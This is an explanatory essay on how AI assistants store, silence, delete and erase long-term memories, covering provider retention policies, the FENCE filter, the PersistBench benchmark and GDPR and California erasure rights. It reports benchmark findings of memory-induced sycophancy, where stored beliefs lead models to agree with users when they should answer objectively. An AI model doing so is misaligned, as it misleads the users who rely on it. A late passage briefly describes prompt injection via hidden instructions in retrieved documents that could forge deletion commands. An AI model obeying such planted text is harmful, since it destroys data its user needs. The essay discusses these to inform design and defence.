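# What an AI assistant with long-term memory should forget, and who decides

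## How assistants remember, and who has a stake in it

For most of their history, AI assistants started each conversation without any information from earlier ones. By late 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot could all keep information about a user and use it in later conversations. This information is the assistant's persistent memory. It saves users from explaining their job or diet again every week. It also means that the provider, the company that runs the assistant and stores its memory, holds things users mentioned once and later regretted sharing, including painful events, as well as facts about relatives and friends who never agreed to this.

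Nadia, an invented user, will serve as an example. She has told her assistant that she plans to leave her job, that she had a miscarriage in March, and that her brother has gone back to drinking. A fourth memory is in her patient record, where an AI assistant at her clinic entered the dose of her medication.

### A fixed model and a store of notes

The language model inside Nadia's assistant did not change when she told it these things. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat* (Loomba and Leong, 2026) separates three things that people group together as memory: what a model learned in training, which is encoded in its parameters (billions of numbers, also called weights); the text available to it during the current exchange, called its context; and whatever the surrounding application saves for later. Chatting almost never changes the parameters. *Memento-Skills* (2026), a paper on agents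 that build their own library of skills, explains that continual retraining is costly and complicated, so most developers deploy a "frozen" model, and anything new has to reach it through its input.

So the application handles memory by saving text in a store outside the model. When Nadia sends a new message, the application searches the store for text that seems relevant, adds it to the prompt, and sends the prompt to the model, which has no other information about her.

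A simpler design would put her entire history into the prompt every time. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026), a study of how to delete messages from such histories, points out that over months of use the messages and shared documents outgrow even a very large context. It describes MemGPT, which keeps all past exchanges in an external store and gives the model only the recent ones, a running summary of the rest, and whatever it retrieves. According to the study, MemGPT and similar systems were designed without considering that users might ask for a message to be deleted.

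Retrieval usually relies on embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) scores a stored memory $m_i$ against a new query $q$ like this:

$$\text{Score}(q, m_i) = w_i \cdot \frac{v_q^\top v_i}{\lVert v_q \rVert \, \lVert v_i \rVert}$$

The vectors $v_q$ and $v_i$ are the embeddings of the query and the memory. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The weight $w_i$, between 0 and 1, represents how much the memory matters, and conventional systems set it to 1 for every memory. The application ranks the memories by score and adds the top few to the query. A question about preparing for an annual review could therefore bring up Nadia's plan to leave, even though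 she did not mention it that day.

She may not know that the note exists. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) examined ChatGPT data from 80 participants and found 2,050 memory entries across 65 of the participants. The participants had initiated 84 of those entries, or 4.1%. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found a similar share in a larger set of 7,051 memory updates. Of these, 4.64% followed a direct command from the user, and ChatGPT extracted the rest on its own from ordinary conversation.

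### Where a remark can end up

The original message about her plan to leave her job is in her chat history. ChatGPT keeps a saved chat until the user deletes it or a workplace's retention policy removes it, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Gemini deletes chats after 18 months by default, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) lists 3 months, 36 months and indefinite retention as alternatives.

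From that message the system may then write derived memories: a summary, an extracted fact, an entry in a profile, or an embedding. ChatGPT's older memory is a list of separate items, and its newer one is a broader summary that the system keeps revising, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Claude keeps short files sorted by topic. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, stores its memories in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. An embedding is the easiest derived memory to overlook because nobody can read it as a sentence, but it also comes from her words.

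If the assistant also drafted her resignation letter, ChatGPT can save the file to a separate Library, where it remains after the chat is gone. If she has connected her email account, the assistant can also find the letter she sent. Google warns that the record of Gemini activity stays intact when a user disconnects an app, and that deleting the activity doesn't remove data that apps have already received from Gemini.

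Companies also keep copies that users cannot see. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, for safety and debugging. Google generally takes around two months to clear deleted data from its storage systems, and its encrypted backups can hold the data for up to six months. Human reviewers read some Gemini chats. Google keeps those chats for up to three years, disconnected from the user's account, even if the user deletes them.

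The last place a chat can go is into training, which can't be undone. Nadia's chats don't change the model she talks to, but they can help train its successors. If users permit training, Anthropic may keep their chats in its training pipelines for up to five years, in de-identified form, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training, but doesn't remove it from training runs already under way or from models already trained, which hold no separate record of the chat to delete.

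### Silencing, deletion and erasure

People say "forget that" and may mean any of three operations.

Silencing keeps a memory but stops the assistant from using or mentioning it. ChatGPT has a button for this, "Don't mention this again", which OpenAI says reduces future references but leaves the original source in place. In the formula above, a system could silence a memory by pushing its weight $w_i$ towards zero. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on persistent memory, argues against treating this as forgetting, because a memory with a low weight is still in the store and the right query can still bring it up.

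Deletion removes a stored item from the place that holds it. The journalist Megan Ellis describes testing this on Gemini in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you* (Ellis, 2026). After she told Gemini to remove the fact that she had two cats, it could no longer answer how many she had, but it retained the fact that she had changed something about cats in her memory summary. If Nadia removed the miscarriage and the assistant retained the fact that she had edited something about a pregnancy, that record would reveal most of what she wanted to delete.

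Erasure removes the item together with its copies and derived memories, so that nobody can recover the information from the system. Data-protection law also grants some people a right to erasure, but here the word refers only to the technical result. To erase the job plan from ChatGPT, Nadia would have to follow every step OpenAI lists. She would delete the saved memory and the chat where she first mentioned the plan, then remove the plan from the memory summary, any other regular or archived chats, the Library and the connected apps. After that she would have to wait for the logs to expire. If the chat had already been used for training, even these steps would not completely erase the plan.

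Ding and colleagues describe most deletion in current systems as "a retrieval edit, not an erasure", because it changes one index and leaves summaries and embeddings in place. Of the works they coded, 269 deal with retrieving memories and 66 with forgetting them. That imbalance partly explains the kind of controls on offer.

### The controls in late 2026

The table lists the general controls according to OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*. Availability varies by plan and region.

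| Assistant | Where users see their memory | What deleting a chat does | Temporary mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Memory summary or list of saved memories; sources under some replies | Leaves saved memories made from it | Creates no memories; a copy may remain for up to 30 days |
| Gemini | Memory summary | Stops Gemini from personalizing with that chat; saved instructions remain | Google keeps the chat for 72 hours |
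| Claude | List of topics, each open to editing | Leaves memory entries made from it | Neither uses nor adds to memory; kept for 30 days by default |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved memories in the personalization settings | Leaves saved memories made from it | Neither uses nor adds to memory; the employer may retain the chat |

The behavior in the third column surprises people. A saved memory is a separate record that the system wrote during the conversation, so deleting the conversation later does not change it. Claude's history shows that this is a design choice. Its older memory, which some Enterprise customers still had, was a synthesis that the system updated every 24 hours from the user's chats, so a deleted chat dropped out of it. The newer version saves topics as the user types, and Anthropic states that entries survive the deletion of the chat behind them. This keeps the memory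 more current, but users who want to remove something have to delete both the chat and the saved entry. Microsoft 365 Copilot uses both designs. Its saved memories stay until the user deletes them, whereas details it has inferred from chat history disappear within seven days after the user deletes every chat that mentioned them.

Deleting only the memory has the opposite weakness, since the chat remains as a source for new memories. OpenAI notes that if a user turns memory off and later back on, ChatGPT may create new memories from chats still in the history.

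Assistants also differ in what happens when a user turns memory off. Claude lets users either pause memory, which keeps everything, or reset it, which permanently deletes everything. In the personal Copilot app that Microsoft released in August 2026, turning off saved memories does not delete existing ones. The user has to delete them one by one or all at once, and there is a separate procedure for deleting chats. In its guidance for the app's earlier version, Microsoft said Copilot would forget its memories of a user's conversations when the user turned off personalization and memory. People used to that version could easily assume that turning off saved memories in the new app also deletes them.

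Temporary chats avoid much of this if the user thinks of them beforehand, but products differ in how fully they separate these chats from memory. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the user chooses at the start whether the chat may draw on existing memories, and can later save it as an ordinary chat that memory can use. Claude's equivalent never draws on memory, and the user cannot convert it into a saved chat, according to Anthropic's *Use incognito chats*.

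These policies use 30-day periods for different purposes. For deleted chats, 30 days is a deadline. OpenAI schedules permanent deletion within that time, and Anthropic clears the chats from its back-end storage within it. OpenAI exempts chats that it has already de-identified and separated from the account, and whatever it must keep for security or legal reasons. For temporary chats and the logs of deleted memories, 30 days is how long the company may deliberately keep a copy. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, it is a grace period. When a user turns off personalization from chat history, Microsoft deletes the resulting inferences after 30 days, but turning the setting back on before then cancels the deletion and restores the old memories (Microsoft, 2026). None of these periods applies to a saved memory that the user has overlooked, so it remains stored.

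### Who has a claim on Nadia's memories

The controls above are designed as if only the wishes of the user, Nadia, matter. That is nearly right for the memory of the miscarriage. The provider stores it and decides which controls exist, but it is hard to think of anyone else with a strong reason to keep it.

Her brother is a bystander, a person whose information reaches an assistant through someone else's use of the assistant. He has no account or settings page, and he may not know that a company holds a note about his drinking.

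How private Nadia's job plan is depends on which account she used. On a work account, her employer's administrators can search, export and delete what Microsoft 365 Copilot remembers about her, and they can also find her temporary chats. If she were a teenager with a linked account, a parent could manage her ChatGPT memory settings. A court could obtain any of the four memories, because providers keep and hand over data when the law requires it. Google gives a lawful subpoena as an example.

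The dose is in a different kind of record. Clinicians may rely on it when they next prescribe, and the clinic may have a retention duty, a legal or professional obligation to keep the record for a set time. Nadia can't delete the dose through her own assistant, and the clinic may not be free to remove it even if she asks.

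## Deciding what to store in the first place

A settings page lets Nadia clean up memories only after they exist, and providers usually decide for her whether to create them. Of seven commercial assistants listed in *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026), only Mistral's leaves memory off until the user turns it on. The five that the paper tested stored a wide range of personal details, including health information.

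### What ChatGPT saves unasked

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* is often cited for its findings that ChatGPT itself started 96% of its memories and that 28% of them contained personal data. Participants obtained their chat histories through their right of access under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), then donated them. The researchers searched the user's message before each memory for words such as "remember", "save" and "forget", and attributed the memory to ChatGPT if they found none. This method misses requests phrased in other words, but larger datasets show a similar pattern. Garimella, in *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, examined 12,112 memories from 766 users and found signs of an explicit request in only 0.6%.

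The study behind the 96% figure used GPT-4o to label every memory according to the GDPR's definitions. Only 7% of memories held data in the GDPR's special categories, such as health, religion and sexual orientation, but 54% of participants had at least one such memory, and 35% had at least one about their health. These figures are approximate, since GPT-4o agreed with human labels 74% of the time on a sample of 100. GPT-4o also labeled 52% of memories as containing psychological information. One recorded a user's fear of failure over major career decisions, which is revealing even though it fits none of the special categories.

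Garimella, who calls the analysis a first pass, estimates that about 65% of the memories hold nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style. But 23 memories contained medical details, with drug names and doses in the ones Garimella checked, and 703 identified someone other than the user.

OpenAI once aimed to steer ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health, unless the user asked, as *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* describes. Its current guidance warns that memory can include sensitive information users share, and suggests temporary chats to users who don't want that.

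### What people wish they had kept out

A temporary chat only helps people who know in advance that they will regret what they type. *What should AI forget?* (Xu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 179 incidents from 146 people in the United States who had told an AI assistant something and later wanted it forgotten. Three researchers independently sorted the first 30 incidents and agreed on draft categories, which two of them then applied to the rest. The incidents from the first 96 participants produced 15 categories, and those from the other 50 added none.

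| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Personal identifying information | Names, addresses, account details |
| Health information | Symptoms, diagnoses, medications |
| Financial information | Income, debt, rent |
| Legal and administrative proceedings | Lawsuits, immigration, custody |
| Professional identity and career-sensitive information | Job searches, performance issues |
| Intimate body and sexual information | Pregnancy, fertility, sexual activity |
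| Romantic and intimate relationships | Dating, breakups, cheating |
| Family and close-relation information | Private facts about parents, siblings or close friends |
| Risky interpersonal relationships | Conflict with coworkers, neighbors or roommates |
| Emotionally vulnerable disclosure | Loneliness, shame, despair |
| Negative self-image | Feeling unattractive or incompetent |
| Adverse life events and traumatic experiences | Bereavement, abuse, serious accidents |
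| Stigmatized or taboo activities | Alcohol or drug use, addiction, recovery |
| Cultural and ethnic background | Ancestry, migration, heritage |
| Ideological beliefs | Religion, politics, activism |

Some of these match the legal lists. The GDPR singles out health, ethnic origin, beliefs and sex life, and California's Consumer Privacy Act adds items such as precise location, account credentials and financial information. Neither list has a category for shame, low self-esteem or a quarrel with a roommate.

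The categories also distinguish between facts about the same ordinary subject. Xu and colleagues give the example of someone who doesn't mind an assistant remembering that they work in tech, but doesn't want it to remember that they are job hunting while still employed. Nadia's plan to leave is this kind of fact, and a filter that blocked only legally sensitive data would let it through.

The survey included only people who had already wanted something forgotten, so it can't show how common any of these wishes are, and Xu and colleagues don't report frequencies as estimates of prevalence. The 15 categories are also very broad, covering names, workplaces, family and money. An assistant that excluded all of them would remember little about a person beyond tastes and projects.

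### FENCE, a filter in front of memory

Xu and colleagues turned the list into a working filter called FENCE. It treats using a remark now and keeping it for later as separate decisions:

1. At setup, the user sees the 15 categories, all switched on, and switches off any that the assistant may remember.
2. When the user sends a message, a small language model running on the local machine labels it with the categories that apply.
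3. FENCE compares the labels with the user's choices. If none match, the conversation stays "normal" and can feed memory.
4. If one matches, the whole conversation becomes "vanishing". The assistant can still draw on it to answer, but nothing from it enters memory. After 24 hours, FENCE removes the conversation from the history and deletes it from the application's database. The user can extend the countdown to three days or a week.
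5. A banner names the categories that FENCE detected. The user can then change the conversation to "protected", which keeps it in the history but out of memory, or back to normal.

Suppose Nadia asks how to request time off after her miscarriage. She gets her answer, and next month's conversations start without that fact. Her message still leaves her machine, because the prototype sends it to Google's Gemini to generate the reply. Xu and colleagues exclude training, access by company staff and data breaches from the scope of their design.

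The filter depends on the model labeling messages correctly. On a test set of 1,300 messages, most of them synthetic, the local model found 82% of the labels that a majority of three researchers had assigned, and 68% of the labels it applied were correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a larger model, found 94% with similar precision. When a model misses a label, the filter may still catch the conversation through another category or a later message. All the models did much worse on messages where the researchers had disagreed. These disagreements were most common over adverse life events, such as whether a severe workplace injury counted as one.

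Fifteen people then tried FENCE and a version with only ordinary memory controls, in varying order, on the same invented problem. Median ratings were higher with FENCE for understanding what the system would remember and why (4.5 versus 3.5 out of 5), trust (4 versus 3 out of 5), and usability (6.25 versus 5.75 out of 7). These differences were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Mental effort was lower with FENCE (3 versus 4 on a nine-point scale), but that difference was not significant. With the ordinary controls, only three participants found the memory settings, while seven simply told the assistant to forget.

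Of the 15 participants, 12 found FENCE easier to understand, and because each person rated both versions, even a trial this small can detect a consistent preference. The trial is weaker evidence on whether people would miss the memories that FENCE kept out. Xu and colleagues report that participants did not experience the protection as a loss of capability. But the sessions lasted about an hour and used a made-up account, while a missing memory affects users weeks later, when they have to explain something again.

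Some participants saw problems with the filter. One pointed out that it would flag a fictional character's trauma, which a novelist would want the assistant to remember. The same participant noted that a single sensitive remark would keep an entire chat out of memory, even if the chat had run for months or years. Xu and colleagues still favor caution, because a user can add a missing memory later, but an unwanted one is hard to undo.

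### When a stored fact changes the wrong answer

An unwanted memory can do harm even if nobody else reads it, because the application puts it into the prompt, where it can distort the reply. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests for two such failures. In cross-domain leakage, a memory from one part of the user's life influences an unrelated answer. In memory-induced sycophancy, a stored belief or trait leads the model to agree with the user when it should answer objectively.

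Their benchmark has 500 items, each pairing a question with 4 to 16 invented memories. Two hundred items test for leakage, 200 test for sycophancy, and 100 check that the model uses a memory when it should. To build the first two sets, the researchers had one model write candidates, kept varying those that made other models fail, and then checked the remaining items on a further group of models. Human reviewers removed unnatural items. Each of the 18 models tested answered every leakage and sycophancy question three times, and another model scored the answers. A model failed an item if any of its three answers was bad.

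The median failure rate was 53% for leakage, about 97% for sycophancy, and 16.5% on items where memory was useful. GPT-5.2 had the lowest failure rates on both safety tests, 4% for leakage and 59% for sycophancy, but it failed to make full use of relevant memories in 23% of the items where memory was useful.

The researchers chose the questions for difficulty and scored them strictly, so these rates don't represent everyday use. If only one answer per question counts, the medians in their data drop to 28% and about 87%. Memory also doesn't explain all the failures, since five models still failed about 30% of the sycophancy items on average with memory switched off. The scoring model could still see the stored beliefs in that test, however, so it may have marked some coincidental agreement as a failure. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

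The content of the memories mattered, though. When the researchers swapped in memories from other items, sycophancy failure rates fell from 59–100%, depending on the model, to 6–42%.

Storing everything and filtering at the moment of use worked poorly when Pulipaka and colleagues tested it. They first admitted only memories whose embeddings were similar enough to the question. Raising the similarity threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut leakage failures from 50% to zero and sycophancy failures from 88% to 14%, but it raised failures on useful memories from 20% to 97%, because the filter excluded almost everything the user would have wanted. Using a second model to pick the relevant memories caused fewer failures on useful memories, but it reduced leakage only to 31% and barely changed sycophancy. They advise developers to keep inappropriate memories out of storage, or at least to stop reusing them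 indiscriminately.

### The people who want an assistant to remember

Storing less also has drawbacks, and they affect some users more than others. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States about what they tell AI assistants. Seven welcomed memory because it spared them from disclosing their disability repeatedly. One blind participant complained that a smart speaker "just cannot remember I'm blind" and kept describing the television visually. Repeating the same facts in every chat is physical work for someone who types slowly. Taheri and colleagues therefore describe memory as an accessibility feature for such users, and warn designers who would weaken it to consider who would be harmed.

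Participants also ran into the failures that PersistBench measures. An assistant that knew about one participant's caregivers ended every answer about drinking water with advice to have them loosen the bottle cap. When the same participant was looking for a place to have dinner with a friend, an assistant objected that the place didn't fit a diet discussed elsewhere. Another participant, who does research for clients, found that an assistant had mistaken a client's details for the participant's own.

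Even so, four of the eight participants who discussed having a "remember this?" button on every message declined it. One said it was impossible to define in advance when a fact would be relevant. Another expected never to use the button because they had rarely noticed when the assistant saved something. Participants were more interested in limiting who could see a memory, where the assistant could use it and how long it lasted. One proposed keeping memories for no more than a year.

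The interviews also suggest that a system could store less without losing the benefit by saving a disabled user's instructions but not their diagnosis. When asked whether they had told an assistant about their disability, six participants first described an instruction, such as asking for text that works with a screen reader.

### Four rules for storing

This is a small case of data minimization, the principle that an organization should collect and keep only the personal data it needs for a given purpose. The GDPR includes this principle but, as Xu and colleagues point out, doesn't specify how a chat should turn into a memory. They argue that a detail shouldn't be kept after a conversation just because it was useful during it. Four rules for deciding what to keep are in use or under discussion, and a product can combine them.

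**Storing by default** requires nothing of users and saves them from repeating themselves. It fits poorly with data minimization, since the system saves remarks in case they become useful. It also gives users little time to reconsider. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* notes that Claude saves memories during a chat. Users therefore can't wait until the end to decide whether an exchange is worth keeping before it is saved.

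Asking users before saving something lets them decide, but often at a bad time. People in Xu and colleagues' survey had overshared while distressed, short of sleep or drunk, and someone in that state may also agree to have the information saved. Asking after every personal remark would also soon annoy people. Asking once per type of information is more practical, and Claude comes close to this. According to Anthropic, when Claude first declines to save something sensitive, it shows a one-time notice that lets the user turn such memories on.

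**An assistant can exclude whole categories of information.** By default, Claude doesn't store information about health, ethnicity, religion, politics, gender identity and similar topics. According to Anthropic, users who opt in see a notice each time Claude saves something of this kind, and Claude still refuses to store criminal history, immigration status or government identification numbers. Exclusion protects people who never open the settings, but a category is a crude guide to what someone wants kept. For example, a user may want every health detail left out except a gluten allergy. The provider's list may also have gaps. Xu and colleagues note that Anthropic's public list doesn't mention career-sensitive facts, emotional vulnerability or negative self-image.

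**Store with an expiry date.** A memory can be useful for a month and a liability after that. A fixed date deals with this directly, because the system deletes the memory when the date arrives, however often it has used it. Automatic decay is a looser version. Gu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *FSFM*, borrow a curve from the psychology of human forgetting:

$$\text{Retention}(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$$

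Here $t$ is the time since the system last reinforced the memory, and $\lambda$ is a decay rate that varies with the type and importance of the memory. With $\lambda = 0.1$ per day, retention falls to half in a week and to 5% in 30 days. Each reinforcement resets $t$ to zero, and frequent use counts as reinforcement.

That makes sense for clearing out clutter, but it is a poor guide to what a person wants gone. If the assistant retrieves the memory of Nadia's miscarriage whenever she asks about sleep or stress, that memory never fades. A low score also only silences an entry, which stays stored until the system deletes it. Gu and colleagues tested their framework on customer-service records from China Mobile, their own employer, and measured efficiency, content quality and security. They report faster retrieval and the removal of all hazardous content, but this is little evidence of how the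 framework would handle personal memories. A fixed deletion date is safer for those.

### Applying the rules to Nadia

The case for storing her brother's drinking is the weakest. An assistant that stores by default would keep it, and one that asks first would ask Nadia but not him. FENCE would cover it under two headings, family and stigmatized activities. Anthropic's list refers to the user's own health, so it is less clear whether Claude's default would exclude it. If Nadia wants continuing help, a note that she is looking for advice on supporting a relative would be nearly as useful, without recording who he is or what is wrong.

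Exclusion by category fails for the medication dose, because a rule against storing health information would remove a fact that her next prescriber may need. The clinic's assistant should record the dose with its date and source. Letting that record decay would be dangerous, because a dose that nobody has mentioned for a year may still be current. If she also mentions the dose to her personal assistant, that assistant has little reason to keep a copy, which will be wrong as soon as the clinic changes the prescription.

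The miscarriage should stay out of memory unless Nadia chooses otherwise. It falls under three of the 15 categories, and a reminder in an unrelated answer could hurt her. She might still want the assistant to know, so that she doesn't have to explain again or read cheerful advice about pregnancy. Minimization helps less here, because even a note to avoid the subject of pregnancy would reveal most of what it leaves out. Only she can make this choice, and a setting she can change later is kinder than a prompt right after she tells the assistant what happened.

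An expiry date suits her plan to change jobs. Remembering the plan saves her from explaining her situation in every chat while she is applying, but it has no use once she has left or changed her mind. The assistant should never store it on a work account, where administrators can search its memory. On a personal account, it could keep the plan for three months and then ask whether she is still looking. The expiry date has to cover the original chat too, or the system could recreate the memory from it. If her email is connected, the same rules have to apply to her messages, because a recruiter's reply would also reveal the plan.

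## Handling a user's request for erasure

Suppose Nadia lives in the EU and wants her job plan erased before its three months are up. She can use the assistant's settings or invoke Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), which lets people require a controller to erase their personal data "without undue delay". The controller is the person or organization that decides why and how to process the data, normally the provider for a personal account and usually the employer for a work account. If Nadia used a work account, she would therefore usually have to ask her employer to erase the record of her plan to leave.

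### Grounds and exceptions

A person who wants data erased needs one of six grounds:

1. The controller no longer needs the data for the purposes for which it collected or used them.
2. The person withdraws the consent on which the controller relied, and the controller has no other legal basis.
3. The person objects to the processing, and the controller has no overriding legitimate reason to continue. An objection to direct marketing succeeds without this test.
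4. The controller processed the data unlawfully.
5. EU or national law requires the controller to erase the data.
6. The controller collected the data when offering an online service to a child.

Nadia's ground for having the job plan erased depends on the provider's legal basis for keeping memories. If the basis is consent, she can withdraw it. If it is the provider's legitimate interests, she can object, and the provider would need compelling reasons to keep a note about her career. If it is the provider's contract with her, she can do neither and has to argue that the provider no longer needs the plan. That should be easy, since the provider stored the plan to help her and she no longer wants the help. The miscarriage is simpler because it is health information, which a provider of a general-purpose assistant can usually store only with explicit consent, which she can withdraw.

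Even when a ground applies, the controller may refuse to the extent that it needs the data for one of these purposes:

- exercising the right of freedom of expression and information;
- complying with a legal obligation under EU or national law, or performing a public task;
- serving the public interest in public health;
- archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it;
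- establishing, exercising or defending legal claims.

The words "to the extent" limit all five exceptions. A provider that must keep Nadia's invoices for tax purposes can't use that duty to justify keeping her chats. None of the exceptions obviously covers the job plan. The last might if she were already in a dispute with the provider over its assistant's advice about resigning. But a general worry that some user may sue one day is a weak reason to keep everything. The exceptions are more likely to cover the dose in her patient record, which the clinic may have to keep.

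These rules may change slightly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package, including narrowing the definition of personal data. White, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that the member states kept the existing definition in the position they agreed in October 2026. They also want to simplify how organizations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). In an earlier draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Council of the EU was mainly concerned with people who abuse the right to see their data, but it noted that repeated requests are not automatically excessive, which is important for users who have to ask again because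 a deleted memory came back.

Critics still expect the package to do harm. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes a European Trade Union Institute study that found the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data-protection rights. The existing rules apply for now, because negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has agreed its own position.

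### Working out what the user wants

Some people tell an assistant to forget something, as seven participants in the FENCE trial did. A message such as "Delete everything you have about me leaving my job" appears to be a legal request, even if only software has read it. The GDPR doesn't require people to use particular wording or mention Article 17, and controllers must make it easy for people to use their rights.

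If an assistant carries out deletion commands typed into the chat, its provider has a poor argument for insisting that erasure requests go through a privacy form. Guidelines on access requests from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national data-protection authorities, give that argument some support. They excuse a controller from acting on a message sent through a channel clearly not meant for such requests, as long as it offers a suitable one. California's privacy regulations address the problem more directly, requiring a business that receives a request through the wrong channel either to treat it as valid or to explain how to submit it properly.

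Many messages containing "forget that" have nothing to do with stored data, such as "forget that, let's do Thursday" from someone planning a dinner. A workable rule is to check whether the user is asking to have information about them removed. If so, the assistant should record the date and pass the request to the team or system that handles erasure. If it can't tell, it should ask the user.

The assistant also needs to ask whether the user wants silencing or erasure, describing what each would do: "Should I stop bringing this up, or should we delete it everywhere?" Silencing alone does not satisfy a request for erasure, but it is useful while the provider considers the request. Article 18 of the GDPR provides for "restriction", which lets a controller store data but, with few exceptions, requires the person's consent for any other use. This is stricter than a button that only reduces mentions,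 since it would also stop the provider from training on the data.

The hardest part is often deciding what the request covers. Most deletion tools erase a whole account or a single item, but Nadia wants everything on a topic erased. She can't list derived memories she has never seen, so the provider has to search for them. It should interpret her request broadly and show her what it found before erasing anything, because the results might include a CV she still needs.

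If the provider disclosed the data to others, it must then tell each recipient about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. For example, if the assistant sent Nadia's plan to a job-search app, the provider should tell the app's operator. If she asks who the recipients are, the provider must tell her, according to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*. If the provider had made the information public, it would also have to take reasonable steps to tell other controllers that she wants links to it and copies of it erased.

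### Checking who made the request

Under the GDPR, a controller that reasonably doubts a requester's identity may ask for the information it needs to confirm who they are. This doesn't justify demanding a passport from everyone. If Nadia is logged in, asking for her password again would usually be enough, and a copy of her passport would be more sensitive than many of the notes she wants removed.

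Being logged in doesn't prove that she typed the request, though. Her partner might have picked up her unlocked phone, or the request might have come from an attacker. Loomba and Leong warn that attackers have an incentive to manipulate an assistant's memory, for example by hiding instructions in a document or web page that it reads. Those instructions could include a deletion command. An assistant should therefore accept deletion commands only from the user's own messages, never from text it has retrieved.

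A forged request for erasure destroys information rather than exposing it, as a forged request for access would. An abusive partner could erase a record of incidents that the user was keeping as evidence, or a disabled user could lose the instructions that make the assistant usable. The provider's reply can also expose information, because a message confirming that it has erased "your plan to leave your job" would reveal the plan to anyone else who read it. It is safer to send the confirmation to the contact address already on the account and to leave out the content of the memory.

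California's regulations require businesses to verify a requester's identity more strictly when a wrongful deletion would cause more harm. Their example is that deleting family photographs may require more certainty than deleting browsing history. Users with password-protected accounts must authenticate again before a deletion, and businesses may ask for a separate confirmation.

A provider can apply the same idea to assistant memory: stop using the item at once, then erase it after the user confirms. If someone forged the request, the account holder can restore the memory before it is erased. The delay should last days, not weeks, because a long series of checks would let a provider wear down people with valid requests.

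### Nadia's request, date by date

Nadia types her request into the chat on September 1, 2026. The GDPR gives the provider at most one month from receipt to tell her what it has done, so the deadline is October 1, even if no employee sees the message until the following week.

The provider silences the plan that day. Because the request came from a new device, the provider asks her on September 2 to log in again, and she does so on September 4. The EDPB's guidelines allow a controller to pause the response deadline while it waits for proof of identity, provided that it asked promptly. That could give the provider two extra days, but it does not need them.

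By September 10 the provider has found the chat, the saved memory, two lines in a summary and the draft of Nadia's resignation letter. Nadia keeps the letter, and the provider deletes the rest and notifies the job-search app. It should then write to her promptly rather than wait for the October 1 deadline, because the GDPR requires it both to erase the data and to report on her request without undue delay.

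If the provider refuses, it must tell her why by October 1, and that she can complain to a data-protection authority or go to court. It could extend the deadline by two months, to December 1, if the complexity or number of requests made this necessary, but it would have to tell her so, with reasons, by October 1. One person's request about one topic is unlikely to justify an extension, and a badly organized memory store is a poor reason for one.

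Copies of the plan may remain after the assistant answers Nadia's erasure request on September 10. If the provider keeps logs of deleted memories for 30 days, as OpenAI may, the plan will stay in them until October 10. If its backups last six months, like Google's, the plan could remain there until March 2027. An honest assistant would give Nadia those dates instead of telling her that everything is gone.

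Erasure should be free for the user. A controller can charge a reasonable fee or refuse only if the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive, and the controller has to prove that it is.

### California's right to delete, and data the assistant inferred

If Nadia lived in California, she would not need a legal ground for her request. The table compares the GDPR with the *California Consumer Privacy Act*, using the law firm Greenberg Traurig's copy of the statute.

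| | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the request | One of six grounds | None needed |
| Information covered | Personal data about the person, whatever the source | Personal information that the business collected from the person |
| Time limit | One month, plus two if necessary | 45 days, plus 45 if necessary |
| Identity | Controller may ask for more if it has reasonable doubts | Business must be able to verify the request |
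| Others to notify | Each recipient of the data | Service providers and contractors, plus third parties that bought or received the data |
| Exceptions | Five | Eight, including fixing errors and some internal uses |

If Nadia made a request on September 1, the provider would have to respond by October 16, or by November 30 with an extension. Checking her identity would not move the deadline. The internal-use exception could be wide, because it covers uses that a consumer would reasonably expect from the business. A provider would struggle to justify keeping a memory under this exception when the consumer has just asked to delete it, but might invoke it to keep records of how the memory system performed.

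Suppose Nadia tells an assistant that she is applying for jobs, and it infers that she is unhappy with her manager and may be short of money, then adds both inferences to her profile. Under the GDPR, all three pieces of information are personal data, because the definition covers any information relating to an identifiable person. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach in *Nowak* (2017), when it held that an examiner's comments on an exam script were the candidate's personal data. Nadia can therefore ask to have the inferences erased along with her message.

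In California, inferences used to profile a consumer also count as personal information, as Loomba and Leong note. But the right to delete covers only what a business has collected "from the consumer". Read literally, that wording would let a provider delete Nadia's message but keep its conclusion about her manager. A saved memory that restates her own words, such as "plans to leave her job", is still information collected from her, so she has a strong case for having it deleted. Her case weakens as the system adds more of its own inferences to a memory.

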